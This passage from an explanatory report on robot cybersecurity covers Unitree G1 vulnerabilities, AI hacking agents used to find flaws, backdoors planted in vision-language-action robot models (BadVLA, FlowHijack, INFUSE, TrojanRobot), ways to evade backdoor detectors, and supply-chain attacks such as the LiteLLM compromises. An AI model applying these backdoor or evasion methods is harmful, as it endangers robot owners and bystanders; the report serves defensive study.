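BeyondMachines lists four CVE numbers for UniPwn, with severity scores from 4.7 to 8.2 out of 10. According to Pandaily, Unitree said on 29 September 2025, nine days after the disclosure, that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release the update.

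Taking over a fleet of robots takes less work if they all share one key. If extracting a key takes 100 hours and every robot has its own, taking over 1,000 robots takes 100,000 hours. With a shared key, it takes 100 hours plus the time needed to get near each robot.

#### Data leaving the G1

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre found more shared keys when they audited the G1 in 2025. Their paper, also in the *Cybersecurity AI* series, summarizes the longer *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). Two layers of encryption protected the robot's settings. The team broke the outer layer, which used one key for the whole fleet, but only partly worked out the inner one. They nevertheless called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table even lists it as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their findings.

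The team also found that the G1 connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and sent them a report every 300 seconds, without notifying the operator. Each report held about 4.5 kilobytes of data on the robot's battery, joints, orientation and software state. The paper describes the robot as a surveillance Trojan horse because it also has cameras, microphones and LiDAR. The researchers couldn't confirm that it uploaded audio, video or maps, but they found these streams unencrypted on the local network, where anyone connected could record them.

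A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, yet the paper gives a data rate of 1.03 million bits per second for the main server. Sustained for the whole ten-minute capture, that rate would have produced about 77 megabytes. Either the rate describes brief bursts or the robot sent much more than the reports the team decoded. A longer capture that accounted for all the traffic could show which explanation is correct.

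In a second test, the team ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's own computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared to log in to the maker's servers. The team held back the final step for ethical reasons, so the test doesn't show whether the attack on the servers would have worked. It does show that a hijacked robot, like any hijacked computer, can be a base for attacks on other systems.

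#### UniBLEed

Laflamme spent about three months working on the G1 EDU, the version for research and education, and in August 2026 published two ways to get root access to it. According to Xakep, a Russian technology magazine, the methods work on hardware revision V1.0 with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and he reproduced them on four robots.

The first, CVE-2026-76639, can be exploited from the local network. The G1's chatbot lets users upload files as background knowledge. The upload function didn't check where it was saving them, so an attacker could put a program in a folder that another service trusted, and that service would run it as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) adds that the robot accepted control messages from the network without authentication. The insecure upload function came with the chatbot, but the flaw was not in the language model.

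The second, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. By this time, Unitree had replaced its fleet-wide Bluetooth key with a separate key for each robot. A robot would give a stranger its key only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. However, the service did so for any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi setup, where a buffer overflow gave him root. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold and overwrites adjacent memory.

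The operating system made this harder by loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. Laflamme used the first flaw to locate the Bluetooth program, so fixing that flaw would also have blocked his version of the second attack, even though the two flaws have separate CVE numbers.

The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree fixed the ownership check in July. Since then, an attacker has needed either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The official description, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), is out of date on this point because it describes an attack without pairing or credentials.

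At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed firmware version. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported Laflamme's account that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he had not checked this himself. The update is worth installing, but nobody has independently confirmed that it works.

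Researchers seem to differ on how well Unitree works with them. Laflamme praised its security team, which paid him $5,000 for the two attacks. Months earlier, the group that published the flaw in the update files had decided not to contact the company. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) attributes that decision to the company's past hostility to such reports.

#### Could a worm spread between robots?

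Makris and Finisterre warned that UniPwn could spread as a worm, with each hijacked robot scanning for others in Bluetooth range and taking them over, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Laflamme tested this for UniBLEed with two G1 robots in one room, and the first robot successfully attacked the second.

Two robots are enough to show that the mechanism works but not how far it would spread. That depends on the average number of new robots each hijacked robot infects:

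$$R = c\,p$$

Here *c* is the number of vulnerable robots that come within range before the owner cleans the hijacked one, and *p* is the chance that an attack on one of them succeeds. If *p* is 0.5 and each robot in a laboratory comes within range of three others, *R* is 1.5, and new infections grow by half with each round until the worm runs out of robots to infect. If each robot comes within range of only one other, *R* is 0.5, and one hijacked robot leads on average to one further infection in total. A worm that relies on Bluetooth therefore threatens warehouses and campuses full of the same model much more than homes. A later section covers a demonstration in Shanghai in which one robot took over another.

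The usual severity score doesn't account for an attack spreading to other robots or injuring bystanders. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth attack at 7.7 out of 10, on the assumption that it affects nothing beyond the vulnerable system.

### What AI agents do to the cost of an attack

The expense of three months of an expert's time has protected many robots. In the consumer-robot study, researchers tested how much of that work an AI agent could do. They gave it the names of three products and let it look for flaws while a person supervised. The agent helped them find 38 flaws: 9 in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in the Hypershell exoskeleton and 17 in the HOBOT window cleaner.

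The lawnmower gave root access to anyone on its network through a debugging service that needed no password. It also stored a login that worked for the whole fleet, and the researchers were able to list 267 mowers through the maker's server and confirm that they could send commands to them. On the window cleaner, the researchers ran 16 commands without authentication, including commands that control the motors. An attacker might be able to switch off the suction while the robot was clinging to a window. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone and had commands that control its motors. The researchers did not confirm a suspected flaw that might reverse a motor's behaviour.

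According to the study, the agent took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for experts, or about 11 minutes per flaw instead of 52. The comparison is rough because the times were not controlled measurements. The abstract's claim that the work would previously have taken "months" doesn't fit the 33-hour estimate. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. These were simple flaws, mostly missing passwords, that experts would find quickly too.

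The claim that anyone can now do this is also untested, because professionals supervised the agent. To support it, someone would have to give the same agent to beginners. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and benefits commercially from alarming results. The team also rated the severity of the flaws itself and chose not to apply for CVE numbers, so there has been less outside scrutiny than usual.

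Despite these reservations, the cost of attack is probably falling. Finding flaws five times faster matters most for cheap products that experts never examined. For publicly known flaws, the study cites research in which language models reproduced working exploits for an average of $2.77 each. The models are also improving. In December 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found, without hints, 11 of 21 known logic errors in software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A manufacturer can use the same tools to find its own flaws before attackers do, but this helps only if it then fixes them. When the researchers tried to report the exoskeleton's flaws, Hypershell replied that it was not accepting such reports.

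### Counting the known flaws

A database launched on 2 December 2026 collects publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it was built by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, and the security company VicOne. The first analysis used records up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
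|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws open to attack over a network, with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Most of the 1,134 records concern things other than robots, so the first figure shouldn't be read as a statement about robots. An attacker needed to touch the hardware in only eight of the records. The safety figure is the group's own judgement, and the group stresses that it doesn't represent proven attacks.

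About half of the robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the remaining flaws may have fixes that nobody has confirmed. For example, an available firmware version reportedly fixes the UniBLEed flaws, but nobody has verified that it does. The database counts only flaws that people have found and published, so it can't show what share of working robots are vulnerable.

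### Which defences would have helped

Secure boot makes a computer use a key built into its chip to check the signature on its system software each time it starts. The other three defences in the table are signed firmware, authenticated messages and a separate network for the robot. The entries are judgements based on how each attack worked, since nobody has tested every combination of attack and defence.

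| Attack | Secure boot | Signed firmware | Authenticated messages | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn over Bluetooth | no | no | yes, with a key for each robot | no |
| UniBLEed over Bluetooth | no | no | partly | no |
| Root on the Go2 through DDS | no | no | yes | partly |
| Altered update file | partly | yes | no | no |
| G1 reports to outside servers | no | no | no | yes, if it blocks outgoing traffic |

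Secure boot protects least against these attacks because they exploit the maker's own, correctly signed software while it runs. It can remove malware that altered the system files, since the robot would not start with them, but the attacker could get back in through the same flaw. It might also miss things the attacker stored as data, such as the malicious button link on the Go2, or a changed weights file if the maker had not signed the weights. Secure boot also takes control away from owners. Qu and colleagues modified the software on a consumer G1 to unlock movements that Unitree had restricted. A strict check would prevent such changes even when the owner had a good reason for them.

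Signed firmware would fix the update flaws in the Unitree robots and the exoskeleton, and it takes few enough resources that there is little excuse for leaving it out. The robot should also refuse older versions, because an old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

Authentication would have prevented the most attacks, including those that let strangers command the Go2, the window cleaner and the exoskeleton. But each robot needs its own keys, and the system that hands them out has to check who is asking. UniBLEed succeeded because the second requirement wasn't met. Authentication can't help once an attacker has root on a computer allowed to send commands, because that computer holds a valid key and its false messages will pass every check. A builder can limit the damage by giving each program permission only for the topics it needs and keeping the most dangerous permissions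 on a separate computer.

Network separation is the one defence an owner can add without the maker's help. Putting the robot on its own Wi-Fi network keeps an attacker who hijacks either the robot or a laptop from reaching the other. It doesn't block Bluetooth, and the Hookii lawnmower had a mobile-phone connection that bypassed the owner's Wi-Fi. Blocking the G1's outgoing traffic would stop its regular reports but might also cut off security fixes, because the robot uses the same servers to coordinate updates.

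A separate network also doesn't protect a robot from an attacker who gets onto it. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch its cameras and steer it. Another flaw let an attacker on the network cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control. INCIBE had no fix to report.

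Alias Robotics offers a different kind of defence, an AI agent that monitors the robot for intrusions and responds to them. In *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the company's attacking agent targeted a G1 and a Hookii lawnmower, first without this product and then with it. The product detected the intrusion in under 8 seconds on the G1, which kept working, and in under 12 seconds on the mower, which stopped safely. The same company makes the attacker and the defence, so an independent test would be much more convincing. The paper also attributes 38 flaws to the lawnmower, but the earlier study found nine in the lawnmower and 38 across all three robots.

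Eight seconds may be fast enough to stop an attacker from copying a map of a house, but a robot walking at 1 metre per second covers 8 metres in that time, and an arm can hit someone in less than one second. Preventing a deliberate injury would still depend on force and speed limits that the hijacked computer can't change.

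## Ecosystems: tampered models from suppliers

An owner can fully secure a robot's computer and still install a policy that someone tampered with before delivery. The attacker in this section trains the model, publishes it for download or builds it into the robot, and so controls much more than someone who contributes poisoned recordings.

A malicious supplier can train the model three times, test the trigger on each copy and ship the one where it works. This makes an unreliable trigger, such as DropVLA's added word, more useful to a supplier than to a data poisoner, who can't choose which training run the developer releases. The supplier also chooses the loss function, which weights to train and when to stop.

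Ideally, this attacker would solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{hidden}}\big(F(\theta)\big) + \mu\, L_{\text{visible}}(\theta).$$

*L*_normal is low when the model does its ordinary tasks well, and *L*_hidden is low when the trigger produces the bad behaviour. *F* stands for any training the buyer does later, so a low *L*_hidden also means that the backdoor survived it. *L*_visible measures how odd the triggered robot looks to a detector, and *λ* and *μ* set how much each goal matters. Each method below solves only part of the problem.

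### BadVLA: hiding the trigger in what the model sees

BadVLA, the 2025 attack by Zhou et al., assumes that the buyer has hired an outside training service. The service trains the model in two stages with separate objectives.

In the first stage, the attacker trains only the part that turns images into features, and keeps the original model, *f*_ref, for comparison. The loss is

$$L_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f_\theta(x_i) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2 \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \|f_\theta(x'_i) - f_\theta(x_i)\|^2,$$

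where *x_i* is an ordinary input and *x′_i* is the same input with the trigger added. The first sum keeps the features of ordinary images close to their original values. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes the features of a triggered image away from those of the clean one. The two sets of features started out almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means they point in the same direction). After this stage the similarity was 0.21.

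In the second stage, the attacker freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. The rest learns to do the task from normal features but not how to handle the strange ones, so the arm drifts off course when the trigger appears. Neither stage uses a wrong action label, so comparing commands with later images, as suggested for poisoned data, would not detect the attack. With this method, the attacker can make the robot fail but can't choose what it does instead.

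Zhou et al. measure success with a composite score instead of a share of trials:

$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(1,\; \Big(1 - \frac{s_{\text{trig}}}{\hat{s}_{\text{trig}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{s_{\text{norm}}}{\hat{s}_{\text{norm}}}\right)$$

Here *s* is the backdoored model's task success rate with or without the trigger, and *ŝ* is the clean model's rate in the same conditions. Unlike a count of every failure, this measure accounts for the clean model's own failures. But it is relative, so a fall in task success from 90% to 10% scores the same 89% as a fall from 18% to 2%.

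OpenVLA's average score in the LIBERO simulator was 98.3% with a small block drawn on the camera image and 97.8% with a red mug in the scene. The paper also tested two simpler poisoning attacks, and after either one the model completed no tasks, even without a trigger. One paired the trigger with random actions, which may be why it did so badly. These failures are weak evidence that simple poisoning can't work on VLA models, since DropVLA and BackdoorVLA both succeeded with it.

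### FlowHijack: bending a smooth movement

Where the original OpenVLA picks movements from bins, π0 uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a smooth movement in small steps. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement *A* with random noise *ε*:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

This is pure noise at *τ* = 0 and the finished movement at *τ* = 1, where *τ* tracks progress through the calculation. The arm doesn't move until the calculation ends. The network learns to output *A* − *ε*, the velocity that leads straight from the noise to the movement. If the right movement is 5 cm and the noise is −3 cm, the velocity is 8, and ten steps of 0.1 add 0.8 cm each.

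An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, plant a backdoor in this velocity. They assume an attacker who fine-tunes a public model, then releases the result as an improved version. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,L_{\text{FM}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{BD}} + \beta\,L_{\text{mimic}}$$

*L*_FM is the ordinary flow-matching loss on clean data. *L*_BD applies when the trigger is in view and *τ* is below 0.4, and trains the network to steer towards the attacker's movement. *L*_mimic penalises any difference in the length of the velocity with and without the trigger, so that the hijacked arm moves about as fast as usual. Without this term, the hand's speed fluctuated wildly and peaked at about three times its normal maximum, which a simple speed check would catch. Both *α* and *β* were 0.05.

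The attacker can freeze the arm in a fixed pose, or make the gripper close beside the cup by adding a small constant offset to the correct movement.

In flow matching, an early error doesn't always grow through the remaining steps, although An and colleagues argue that it does and that corrupting only the early steps is therefore enough. Suppose that in the example above the network steers the value towards 9 cm during the first four steps and behaves correctly afterwards. The value after four steps is 1.8 cm instead of 0.2 cm. But if 5 cm is the only correct movement, the remaining steps lead to 5 cm from any value, so the arm still moves 5 cm.

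The attack nevertheless worked in the simulator. One possible reason is that the early steps determine which of several plausible movements is made. Another is that the network is never trained on the correct velocity for a triggered image, so the corruption may spread to the later steps. Corrupting the calculation up to *τ* = 0.1 made 23.9% of triggered tasks fail, compared with 57.4% up to 0.2 and 100% up to 0.4, which suggests that the later steps do correct some of the error.

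The triggers are ordinary objects in an unusual state or place, such as an upside-down cup. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, a backdoored arm failed every time the cup was upside down, but only about 10% of the time when it was upright or on its side. The paper reports only case studies for a real Franka arm. In one, a white bag in the background made the gripper miss an ink bottle.

### Inject Once Survive Later: writing where the buyer won't

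Many buyers fine-tune a model on their own recordings before using it, which could overwrite a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* describes INFUSE, a method for planting a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The attacker controls the base model until its release and has no access to it afterwards.

The attacker first fine-tunes a clean copy of the model on several sets of tasks, as buyers might, to find which parts change least. For each part, the attacker measures how much the weights change, how much those changes affect the loss, and how far the part's internal values shift. The visual encoder, the language model and the layer that connects them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the joint positions and produce the actions.

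The attacker then freezes the changeable parts and trains only the stable ones, with the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}\big[\ell(f(x'), y^*)\big],$$

where *y* is the correct action and *y\** is the attacker's. A developer who trained on poisoned data would be minimising almost the same thing without knowing it. The supplier's advantage is in setting *λ* and deciding which weights can move. The researchers also recorded new demonstrations with the trigger, for example a blue mug, in the scene, so the images and movements matched.

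Finally, they fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data, as a buyer would. On OpenVLA, the backdoor's composite score was then 95.3%, compared with 42.2% when they had put the same backdoor into all parts of the model and 10.8% when they had used only the changeable parts. This comparison is the best evidence that the backdoor survives because of its location.

### TrojanRobot: one module too many

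In some robots, a planner passes object names to a separate vision model, which finds the objects, and ordinary software moves the arm. In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attack such a robot without changing any of its models. In their attack, TrojanRobot, the contractor the owner paid to connect the parts adds another model between the planner and the vision model.

The added model receives the camera image and the list of object names. It passes the names on unchanged unless the trigger is present. In that case it alters them, and the vision model, though working normally, finds the wrong objects. For example, if the added model swaps the two names, a robot told to "put the cup on the plate" will try to put the plate on the cup.

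The first version used a small vision-language model fine-tuned on 270 images. It worked in only 17% of trials on a real UR3e arm. The later version used a large general-purpose model with hidden written instructions instead of fine-tuning. It could swap the objects (35% success), replace them all with the same object so that nothing moved (56%), or substitute an object of the attacker's choice (44%).

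The results behind these averages differ widely between vision models. The chosen-object attack succeeded 83% of the time with Qwen-VL-Max, which completed 89% of normal tasks, but never succeeded with MiniGPT-v2, which completed 31%.

TrojanRobot may also be the easiest of these attacks to find, because the added model is a separate component that makes its own requests, and in the later version its instructions are readable text. An owner could find it by listing every model the robot calls and reading the instructions for each one, provided the integrator handed over the real system. The trigger can also misfire, as when GPT-4o mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the blue block that was supposed to activate the attack.

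### The results side by side

All figures in the table are percentages. An asterisk marks the composite score. The FlowHijack figures show the share of triggered tasks that failed, and the TrojanRobot figures show the share of trials in which the robot did what the attacker specified, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Base model | Trigger | Attack success as supplied | Task success without trigger | Attack success after clean fine-tuning | Where |
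|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, original tests | training | OpenVLA | block drawn on image | 98.3* | 95.9 | 71–100* | simulator |
| BadVLA, retested for *Inject Once Survive Later* | training | OpenVLA | – | – | 87.1 | 31.7* | simulator |
| FlowHijack, LIBERO-Goal | training | π0 | object's state | 100 | 94.0 | 67.7 | simulator |
| FlowHijack, LIBERO-Spatial | training | π0 | object's state | 73.3 | 95.8 | 55.6 | simulator |
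| INFUSE | base model's weights | OpenVLA | everyday object | – | 95.0 | 95.3* | simulator |
| INFUSE | base model's weights | π0.5 | everyday object | – | 90.7 | 85.9* | simulator |
| INFUSE | base model's weights | OpenVLA-OFT | everyday object | – | 28.3 | 79.8* | laboratory robot |
| TrojanRobot, small model | one added module | GPT-4-turbo and four vision models | yellow CD | 17 | 53 | – | laboratory robot |
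| TrojanRobot, large model | one added module | GPT-4-turbo and four vision models | block, pen or CD | 35–56 | 50–59 | – | laboratory robot |

INFUSE's score of 79.8% on a real Franka arm makes the attack look much stronger than it was. The clean model completed only 29.3% of tasks on that arm. The backdoored model completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it, so the trigger caused roughly 23 extra failures per hundred trials. In the simulator, the same attack cut success from 95% to about 3%.

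### Fine-tuning doesn't reliably clean a model

Evidence conflicts on whether a buyer can remove a BadVLA backdoor by fine-tuning the model on trusted recordings. Zhou et al. planted the backdoor in a model for one LIBERO suite, fine-tuned it on the other suites and still measured scores of 71% to 100% there. When *Inject Once Survive Later* retested BadVLA, the average was 31.7%.

The two tests may have let different parts of the model change. Zhou et al. don't specify whether the visual part stayed frozen during the later training, and freezing it would have protected the backdoor. Even so, the low retest result is surprising, because BadVLA hides its trigger in a visual layer that was stable in INFUSE's own measurements. Perhaps the later training preserved the strange features but removed the robot's confused reaction to them, since BadVLA never trains a particular wrong action, but nobody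 has tested this. The retest also came from the developers of a competing attack, who had less reason to make BadVLA perform well.

Clean fine-tuning partly weakened FlowHijack. On LIBERO-Goal, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 69.8% after 5,000 steps, but only to 67.7% after another 5,000. Fine-tuning TrojanRobot's small model reduced its correct responses to the trigger from 31.5% to 26.7%.

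INFUSE's backdoor survived fine-tuning best, as expected from its design, but the paper's claim that it survives "arbitrary" fine-tuning is too strong. The training recipes tested left most of the model nearly unchanged. A buyer who retrained the visual encoder and language model much more heavily might remove the backdoor, though this would take more compute and could harm the robot's normal skills.

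### Good scores are part of the attack

All of these attacks aim to preserve normal performance, so a buyer should expect a competent attacker's model to score well on benchmarks. In one test, a model backdoored with FlowHijack outscored the clean model, completing 97.8% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks without the trigger, compared with 95.8%.

Any drop in success rate is usually too small to notice. Across the LIBERO suites, fine-tuned OpenVLA completed 96.4% of tasks without a backdoor and 95.0% with INFUSE's. Telling these rates apart would take about 3,300 trials of each model, by the same method that gave 354 trials for telling 60% from 70%. Even then, the buyer would learn only that one model was slightly worse, and most buyers have no clean version to compare with.

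Testing with unusual objects in view is more useful, but *FlowHijack* shows how specific a trigger can be. A tester who put the right cup on the table but stood it upright would probably have passed the model. The attacker also has to choose how common to make the trigger. A common one, such as someone wearing a watch (an example from *FlowHijack*), will cause unexplained failures and prompt an investigation. A rare one stays hidden longer, but somebody has to bring it to the robot.

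### What a checksum or signature proves

A matching checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone calculated the checksum, and a valid signature shows whose key signed the file. Neither shows how the model will behave when it sees a possible trigger, such as a blue mug on a table.

INFUSE shows the gap because its attacker alters the weights before release. The supplier then calculates the checksum from the poisoned file and signs it, so every check passes. The checks also pass if the supplier is honest but one employee, or an intruder on the training server, altered the weights before signing.

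Signatures are still useful because they expose a swapped file, link the model to its supplier after an incident, and help other buyers find out whether they have the same file. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the supplier's signature no longer matches, and the buyer has to sign the new model and record which file it came from. If the robot uses a planner or vision model through an outside company's service, the buyer has no weights to check.

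In the TrojanRobot attack, an added model causes the harm, so every original model could still have a valid signature. A signed list of permitted components would reveal the added model only if someone other than the integrator had written the list.

### Looking inside the model

Inspecting weights is difficult because no single weight represents "blue mug", and legitimate fine-tuning also changes millions of them. *Inject Once Survive Later* tested an audit that resets a share of the model's modules to try to remove suspicious changes. Resetting 20% of them lowered the attack's score only from 95.3% to 90.4%. The paper also suggests looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This seems unlikely to work well against INFUSE, which targets those modules because they change little in clean models too.

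Activations, the values inside the network as it processes an input, reveal more. Anyone comparing the activations for a triggered image with those for a clean one would easily notice BadVLA's drop in similarity from 0.98 to 0.21, but an inspector usually doesn't have a triggered image.

Some defences therefore monitor the model while the robot is working. Fu and colleagues found that in the poisoned models they examined, a trigger drew the model's attention to a small area of the image, and covering that area returned an internal measure of uncertainty to its normal range. Their defence, TrustVLA, looks for such areas and reduced attack success on OpenVLA and π0.5 without retraining. It is better suited to triggers that are visible objects, such as a mug, than to triggers with no specific location in the image, such as the arm's starting position.

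*TMT* (2026) aims to detect backdoors at run time on tasks new to the detector. It also reports early results for cleaning models that carry BadVLA, DropVLA or an object-triggered backdoor. The cleaned models completed between 91.8% and 94.6% of ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks, so the cleaning did little harm to ordinary performance, but these figures do not measure whether it removed the backdoors.

Attackers who know about a detector can also train a model to evade it. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) combined several triggers with an instruction that suppresses the backdoor, and one standard outlier detector's detection rate fell from 96–98% to 1–18%.

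A defender can check the robot's movements without understanding the network. An and colleagues tried rejecting any movement ending more than 10 cm from the target. This cut the fixed-pose attack's success from 100% to 17.8%, but the small-offset attack still succeeded 82.2% of the time, because a gripper can miss a cup by much less than 10 cm. The check also needs a reliable position for the target, and it may accept the wrong movement if that position comes from the same backdoored model.

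## Ecosystems: compromised packages, updates and cloud services

A robot's owner gets more than a policy from other parties. Gong and colleagues also count communication links, cloud services, remote data collection, outside tools and software suppliers as part of the ecosystem that supports a robot. Many of these keep changing after the sale, so a robot that was safe on delivery can become unsafe without anyone touching it.

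| Dependency | What it supplies | Why the next link accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source package | code that the maker builds into its own software | it has the expected name and comes from the usual site |
| Build server | finished software made from source code | the maker runs the server |
| Model file | a policy or vision model | it has the expected name, or a valid signature |
| Over-the-air update | new software or a new model | the maker's signature is valid |
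| Maker's cloud service | commands, maps and keys | the robot has connected to the right address |
| Other robots | positions, maps and warnings | they hold valid keys for the fleet |

Each check in the software supply chain usually covers only the step before it. The robot can check that the maker signed an update, but not what the maker's build server put in it. The build server fetches a package by name and can't detect whether someone has taken over the package author's account, so the robot's security depends on people its owner has never heard of.

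*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) counted 5,322 code repositories related to ROS, belonging to 3,636 owners. Only 76 carried an official mark. It also counted 4,429 Docker images (ready-made bundles of software), which had been downloaded 74.7 million times. Well-known publishers accounted for 89.8% of those downloads. The other 4,400 or so images still had 7.6 million downloads, an average of about 1,700 each. Robot builders clearly do install software from little-known publishers, though the paper stresses that unofficial images are not necessarily malicious.

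### One package, three makers

Suppose three makers each have 2,000 robots in use and build their software with the same package. An attacker who tampers with the package might reach all 6,000 robots through one intrusion, as could happen with a key shared by a whole fleet.

The attack can also fail. Suppose each maker independently has a 10% chance of fetching the bad package before someone withdraws it, and any maker that fetches it sends it to its whole fleet. The attacker then hijacks an average of 600 of the 6,000 robots. Attacking each robot separately, with a 10% chance of success each time, gives the same average, but the results of the package attack vary much more because each fleet is hijacked either entirely or not at all.

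| Robots hijacked | Through the package | Through 6,000 separate intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.9% | almost never |
| 500 to 700 | never | almost always |
| 2,000 | 24.3% | almost never |
| 4,000 | 2.7% | almost never |
| 6,000 | 0.1% | almost never |

Most attempts through the package fail, but about one in four takes over a maker's entire fleet. A few years without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence that a maker is safe. The makers' risks may also not be independent. If all three use the same Docker image, they either all get the bad package or all avoid it, and the chance of losing 6,000 robots rises from 0.1% to 10%.

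### A tampered security tool for ROS 2

In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib and colleagues (2025) attacked SROS2, the tools that manage keys and certificates for ROS 2 programs. They altered the package containing SROS2's commands so that creating a set of keys also sent a copy to the attacker. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) explains that the attacker could disguise the outgoing copies as routine network look-ups.

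Encryption between the programs worked as designed but didn't help, because the attacker had copies of valid keys and permissions. The forged messages therefore set off no authentication alarm. Replacing the keys wouldn't help either if the owner made the new ones with the same tampered tool.

The test used a QCar2, a small research vehicle, following a route with four stop signs in a laboratory. Forged control messages made it brake, keep accelerating or turn in continuous loops, and forged perception messages made it detect stop signs that weren't there or miss real ones. This is good evidence of what an attacker can do with stolen keys, but the experiment began with the tampered package already installed, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to get a builder to install one.

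The underlying weakness was already known in 2019, when *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* pointed out that ROS 2's security features depend on the operating system and libraries being sound, but don't keep checking that they are. In one of its examples, an adversary replaces the encryption library with an altered copy that steals a sensor's data. Encryption can't protect data from the library that performs it, because the library has to handle the data in readable form at some point.

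### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

The ROS 2 attack was an experiment, but criminals compromised LiteLLM, a widely used Python package, twice in 2026. LiteLLM lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface, and a robot builder might use it to connect a planner.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to a campaign by a group called TeamPCP. The campaign began on 19 March with Trivy, a program that developers use to scan their software for flaws. Two malicious releases of LiteLLM followed on 24 March, and two of another package, Telnyx, on 27 March. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public site that distributes Python packages, confirms that the Trivy compromise had exposed a token, which works like a password for programs. The malware collected more passwords and keys from the machines that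 installed it. If any of these let the attackers publish releases of another package, they could repeat the attack through that package.

People and build servers downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The package is normally downloaded roughly 1,700 times a minute, and the malicious releases accounted for about 780 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), which presents LiteLLM's account, gives the exposure as about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, far above the package's normal rate.

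A maker that rebuilt its software with the newest packages once a day, at a random time, would have had a 10.6% chance of fetching a malicious release, close to the 10% in the example of the three makers.

It isn't known whether any robot was affected, and PyPI's report mentions none. In 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid, but that was before this incident and covers only one kind of robot. The malware could also harm a robot without running on it. On a robot maker's build server, it might steal the keys to the maker's cloud service or updates, which the attacker could use later. Data stolen in the March attack was still around in August, when the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

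After March, LiteLLM made its releases much harder to tamper with. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a new release pipeline for building and publishing packages, with isolated environments and stronger checks. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the company signed its images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish.

The second attack got past all of this. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's own investigation. In May someone had put the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used it to get a token belonging to the organisation's owner, and then tokens for two engineers. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any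 two engineers could publish together. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Help Net Security reports that a third account deleted the records.

LiteLLM (2026) reports that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Many ROS 2 tools run on Python, so they would probably have started the malware on any robot with that version installed.

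This release had about 49,000 downloads in 101 minutes, roughly a fifth of the normal rate. In March, the share of the normal rate was more than twice as high. More developers may have stopped taking the newest version automatically, but the comparison is rough because the two counts come from different sources.

### Model files that run code

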